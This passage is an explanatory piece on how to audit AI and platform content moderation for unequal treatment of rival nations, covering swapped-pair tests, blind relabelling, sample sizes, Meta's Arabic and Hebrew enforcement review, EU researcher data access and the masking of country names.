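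Counting changed verdicts can miss a small but consistent bias. Yang and colleagues had a model decide whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But making the person female consistently moved the model's internal scores towards "nurse", though usually not far enough to change the answer.

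Outsiders often can't see a moderator's internal scores, but repeated runs can partly replace them. If the moderator removes an insult against Greeks in nine of nine runs and the same insult against Turks in six of nine, the majority verdict is the same for both, but the removal rates differ by 33 percentage points. Auditors can calculate this difference for each pair and average it over all 400. Treating the nine runs as nine separate pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is.

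Ordinary variation between runs also depends on the kind of decision. The audit of pain management cites a study in which a clinical model, given the same prompt again, changed its action 2.2 percent of the time on intensive care and 17.9 percent of the time on caution about controlled drugs. A test of a moderator may likewise need separate baselines for clear insults and for accusations against armies.

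Finally, auditors should check that their test can detect bias. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping a patient's gender and asking the model whether the patient was male. For a moderator, auditors could add a line to the prompt telling the model to be lenient about insults against Turks. If the test doesn't detect this planted bias, finding no gap without the line is very little evidence that the moderator enforces its rules equally.

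### Checking real posts

Collections of removed posts are the most common evidence in arguments about bias. They can show what kinds of mistakes a platform makes, but not how often it makes them, because they don't include the posts it left up. Human Rights Watch (2023), for example, reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries, mostly of content supporting Palestinians, and acknowledged that the cases weren't necessarily representative.

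Checking only removed posts can miss unequal enforcement. Suppose auditors relabel the 1,000 posts removed from each side in a month and find that 100 of each side's were harmless. The error rate among removals is 10 percent for both sides. But if side A wrote 10,000 harmless posts that month and side B wrote 2,000, A lost 1 percent of its harmless posts and B lost 5 percent.

Auditors therefore need posts that stayed up as well as posts that came down. Since most platforms remove only a small share of posts, auditors should sample the two groups separately and scale up the results. Suppose side A wrote 50,000 comments and the platform removed 1,000 of them. The auditors relabel 500 of the removed comments and find that 20 percent were harmless, which implies 200 wrongful removals. They relabel 1,000 of the comments that stayed up and find that 4 percent broke the rule, which implies 1,960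 missed violations. The moderator therefore wrongly removed only 0.4 percent of A's harmless comments but missed 71 percent of A's violations. The auditors then do the same for side B.

The people who relabel the posts shouldn't know the moderator's verdicts, because a verdict can influence the label. They should come from both nations, and the auditors should calculate error rates separately from each nation's labels. If B's users lose more harmless posts under both sets of labels, B has a strong complaint. If each nation's labels show its own users losing more, the two sides probably disagree about the rule, and a larger sample won't settle that.

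The auditors should also record how each post reached the moderator, since organised reporting can make an accurate model remove more of one side's posts.

### How many posts an audit needs

Small differences in error rates take a lot of posts to detect. Suppose the moderator wrongly removes 5 percent of A's harmless posts and 7 percent of B's. The number of harmless posts needed from each side is

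n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. If the error rates were 1 and 1.4 percent, which have the same ratio, the audit would need about 11,600 harmless posts per side.

Nobody knows which posts are harmless until people have labelled them. If 10 percent of A's posts and 20 percent of B's break the rule, the auditors must label about 5,200 posts to find 2,200 harmless ones from each side. If three annotators from each nation label every post, that means about 31,000 labels, or roughly 260 hours of work at 30 seconds each. A large platform can easily do this, but a group of volunteer moderators probably can't.

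### Finding unwritten rules

Removals can also reveal unwritten rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed in 2016 and 2017. The collection contained no comments that had stayed up, so the researchers added some from another source. For each community, they trained a model to predict removals from parts of a comment, then used it to score single words and short phrases.

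In r/politics, the word "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1 for removal, compared with an average of 0.56 across communities. "Do you speak english" scored 0.94. The researchers explain that users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, so the moderators may well have been removing insults that used the word rather than showing prejudice against comments by or about Russians.

The scores also aren't actual probabilities of removal, because the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of removed and other comments. The added comments came from only two months, so some words may have scored high or low because of what was in the news. An auditor could still use the scores to choose words for swapped pairs, then test whether, for example, "Russian spy" and "Ukrainian spy" get the same verdict.

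Kim and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to predict the removals. On average, giving it a community's official rules didn't make it more accurate than giving it only the community's name. The written rules apparently left out much of what moderators were enforcing.

Working out why a platform removed a particular post is harder. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets that Twitter had hidden in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. One tweet hidden in India accused the country of using cluster bombs on civilians at the ceasefire line in Kashmir. Models trained on past decisions scored about 93 out of 100 at predicting such decisions, but GPT-4o-mini, without that training, was right only 54 percent of the time.

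The researchers also had language models explain why each tweet should be moderated. These explanations can suggest what to investigate, but a model can give a convincing reason for a removal without any information about the real one. Twitter often hid tweets in one country because that country's government or courts demanded it, so the pattern may reflect those demands more than Twitter's own rules.

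### Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew

BSR's study of Meta during the violence of May 2021 is still the fullest published review of how a platform treated two sides of a national conflict. The Oversight Board had recommended that Meta bring in an independent body to check its Arabic and Hebrew moderation, including its automated systems, for bias. BSR conducted the review from September 2021 to April 2022, before Meta handed much of its moderation to language models.

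BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, examined internal data on enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew, and read individual cases. Its report does not describe any tests with swapped pairs or blind relabelling by Israelis and Palestinians.

BSR found a higher rate of wrongful removals in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. But Meta also wrongly removed some Israeli posts and left up some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. The Hebrew finding is less certain because Meta had no specific measure of missed violations. BSR relied on documents and interviews, which indicated that Meta lacked Hebrew detection software and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On the busiest days, the number of cases also rose to as much as ten times the usual level.

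A test of swapped posts would have missed most of what BSR found. It could show that a model treats two insults differently, but not that the Hebrew speakers have left or that the platform lacks software to find one side's insults. BSR learned these things because Meta let it talk to staff and look at internal records.

The review's main weakness is that outsiders can't check its figures. BSR published no error rates, explaining that Meta's data wasn't reliable enough for detailed disclosure. Its disclaimer says readers shouldn't consider the findings an audit.

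Rights groups welcomed BSR's review, which had found no evidence of intentional bias, but in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) they described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". Error rates couldn't have shown who was right, because an accident and a deliberate policy can produce the same rates.

### What Meta did about it

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to assess six and rejected one, a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms. Meta had already launched software to detect violations in Hebrew. It had also stopped contractors from adding words to block lists without approval from its own experts. An unapproved addition of this kind had hidden #AlAqsa. Meta added that publishing the reply didn't mean it accepted BSR's findings.

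In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. That count is somewhat generous, because Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and Meta said it was already doing four of the 16 before the review. It had dropped four recommendations, including one to give users more specific reasons for penalties. It was still working on a way to report how many posts it removes at governments' request. That number would help auditors, because a government that reports many posts can direct a moderator's attention to one side.

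It is hard to tell whether enforcement became more even. A press report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says internal documents showed no measure of "policy precision" for enforcement in Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. According to the same documents, Meta's policies required moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". A swapped pair would reveal that difference, but the fault would be in the rule, so replacing the model wouldn't fix it.

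Two years after the review, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* complained that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. 7amleh's *Meta’s Role in Amplifying Harmful Content Against Palestinians During Genocide in Gaza* (2025) made a similar accusation about Hebrew incitement. Both organisations campaign on these issues. Their complaints match the pattern BSR found but don't establish current error rates for the two languages.

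Enforcement can also change suddenly in a crisis, so an audit of a quiet month may not apply during a war. Meta described the lower thresholds it introduced after 7 October 2023 as temporary, but it hadn't restored the old ones by 11 December, according to the Oversight Board decision in CYRILLA.

### What European law gives researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the easier one, platforms must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, collect data that is already public. This covers posts that stayed up but not removed posts.

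To get private data, researchers must apply to a national regulator. They need to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can ask for changes if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, mention archives of moderated content as an example of data researchers can request. Together, the two routes could supply the removed posts and the ones left up.

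The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to free expression and to protection from discrimination. Greece and Cyprus are EU members, so an audit of the Famagusta thread should qualify. Researchers studying quarrels between Indians and Pakistanis would have to explain how unequal enforcement affects people in Europe.

All but the smallest platforms must also send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each removal, and the Commission publishes these statements in a database. The entries include the type of violation and whether the platform used automation, but not the post itself. Researchers can use them to spot a sudden jump in removals, but not to judge whether the removals were right.

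Researchers don't always get the data they have a right to. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 also doesn't clearly entitle researchers to run experiments on a platform's moderator. If auditors test a public model with their own prompt, the results may not apply to Meta's model with Meta's prompt. They could post test insults on the platform, but that would break its rules and expose real users to abuse. A platform that wants people to trust its moderator could give outside auditors a private copy to test.

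### Using a language model as the auditor

Auditors could have a language model label 5,000 posts in an afternoon instead of using annotators from two hostile nations. But the audit would then miss any mistakes the model shares with the moderator, just as it would with biased human labels.

Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Wang and Song found that their four models all got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. In many of these cases, the models called abuse of individuals hateful and the benchmark didn't, so the models may sometimes have been right. Either way, four models agreeing is much weaker evidence than four independent judges agreeing.

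When Abboud and colleagues used Claude to compare pairs of answers, they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. This was necessary because Claude gave the same total both times in only 44 percent of pairs. They also fixed the plan for their blind comparison with human annotators before collecting any of the annotators' scores.

In an earlier round, people reviewed scores Claude had already given and agreed with 81 percent of them. The researchers didn't count this as independent confirmation, because seeing a score can influence a person's judgement. A platform that asks annotators to "check the AI's labels" will have the same problem.

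Abboud and colleagues needed a judge to compare long essays, but a spreadsheet is enough to compare two moderation verdicts. A model is more useful for drafting test posts and rewordings, which people can then check.

If an audit needs more labels than people can provide, a model can label the posts, and people from both nations can label a random sample from each side to measure the model's mistakes. The auditors must measure and correct these mistakes separately for each side. If the model wrongly marks 2 percent of A's harmless posts as violations but 8 percent of B's, one overall correction would still overstate how often B's users break the rules.

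### Hiding the countries' names

Auditors can also test whether a nation's name affects the verdict by replacing it with a placeholder. Suppose a moderator removes "Greeks are a nation of thieves" nine times out of nine and the same comment about Turks five times out of nine. Comparing the two shows a difference but not which verdict is unusual. If the moderator also removes "people from Country X are a nation of thieves" nine times out of nine, it is probably being lenient about insults against Turks. Auditors should also replace the names of invented countries with "Country X", to check whether the placeholder itself changes the verdict.

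Hiding a country's identity requires replacing more than its name. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the countries' names, a model could still identify both countries in about 45 percent of the pairs involving active conflicts. When they also replaced nationalities, capitals, leaders and well-known places, the share fell to 10 percent.

Hiding the country names hardly changed Claude's scores for how unequally the models had treated the two countries. It sometimes greatly changed Claude's view of which country had been treated better, as with Iran and Israel. When Claude judged that one country in a pair involving the United States had been treated better, it picked the United States 79 percent of the time with the names visible, but only 54 percent with them hidden. For Ukraine, the figure fell only from 82 to 72 percent. The researchers couldn't tell whether hiding the names had removed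 a prejudice or some relevant knowledge. A second judge model tended to favour one of the two placeholder labels, so auditors should also switch which country is X and which is Y.

A platform could use the same method as a remedy, by having software replace the names before the moderator reads a post. This might work well for a narrow rule against insulting nationalities. The software would have to preserve the difference between a state, its army and its people. For example, "Turkey" could become "Country X", "Turkish soldiers" could become "Country X's soldiers", and "Turks" could become "people from Country X". Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes moderation verdicts more even.

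For other posts, hiding the country would remove the evidence the moderator needs. "We should finish what we started in 1974" is a threat because of what happened in Cyprus that year. Hiding the year would hide the threat, but leaving it in would let the model easily guess the countries. Replacing the slur "taziks" with "people from Country X" would remove the insult. A model can't recognise denial of the Bucha massacre if it doesn't know the post is about Bucha. Even with names removed, a post written in Turkish reveals a lot about its author.

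A safer approach is to have the moderator judge each post with and without the names, and to send the post to a person if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgments, but the person sees the original text, so no context is lost. The platform would still have to test the software that hides the names. If it recognises every nickname for Greeks but misses several for Turks, it will treat posts about the two nations differently before the moderator sees them.
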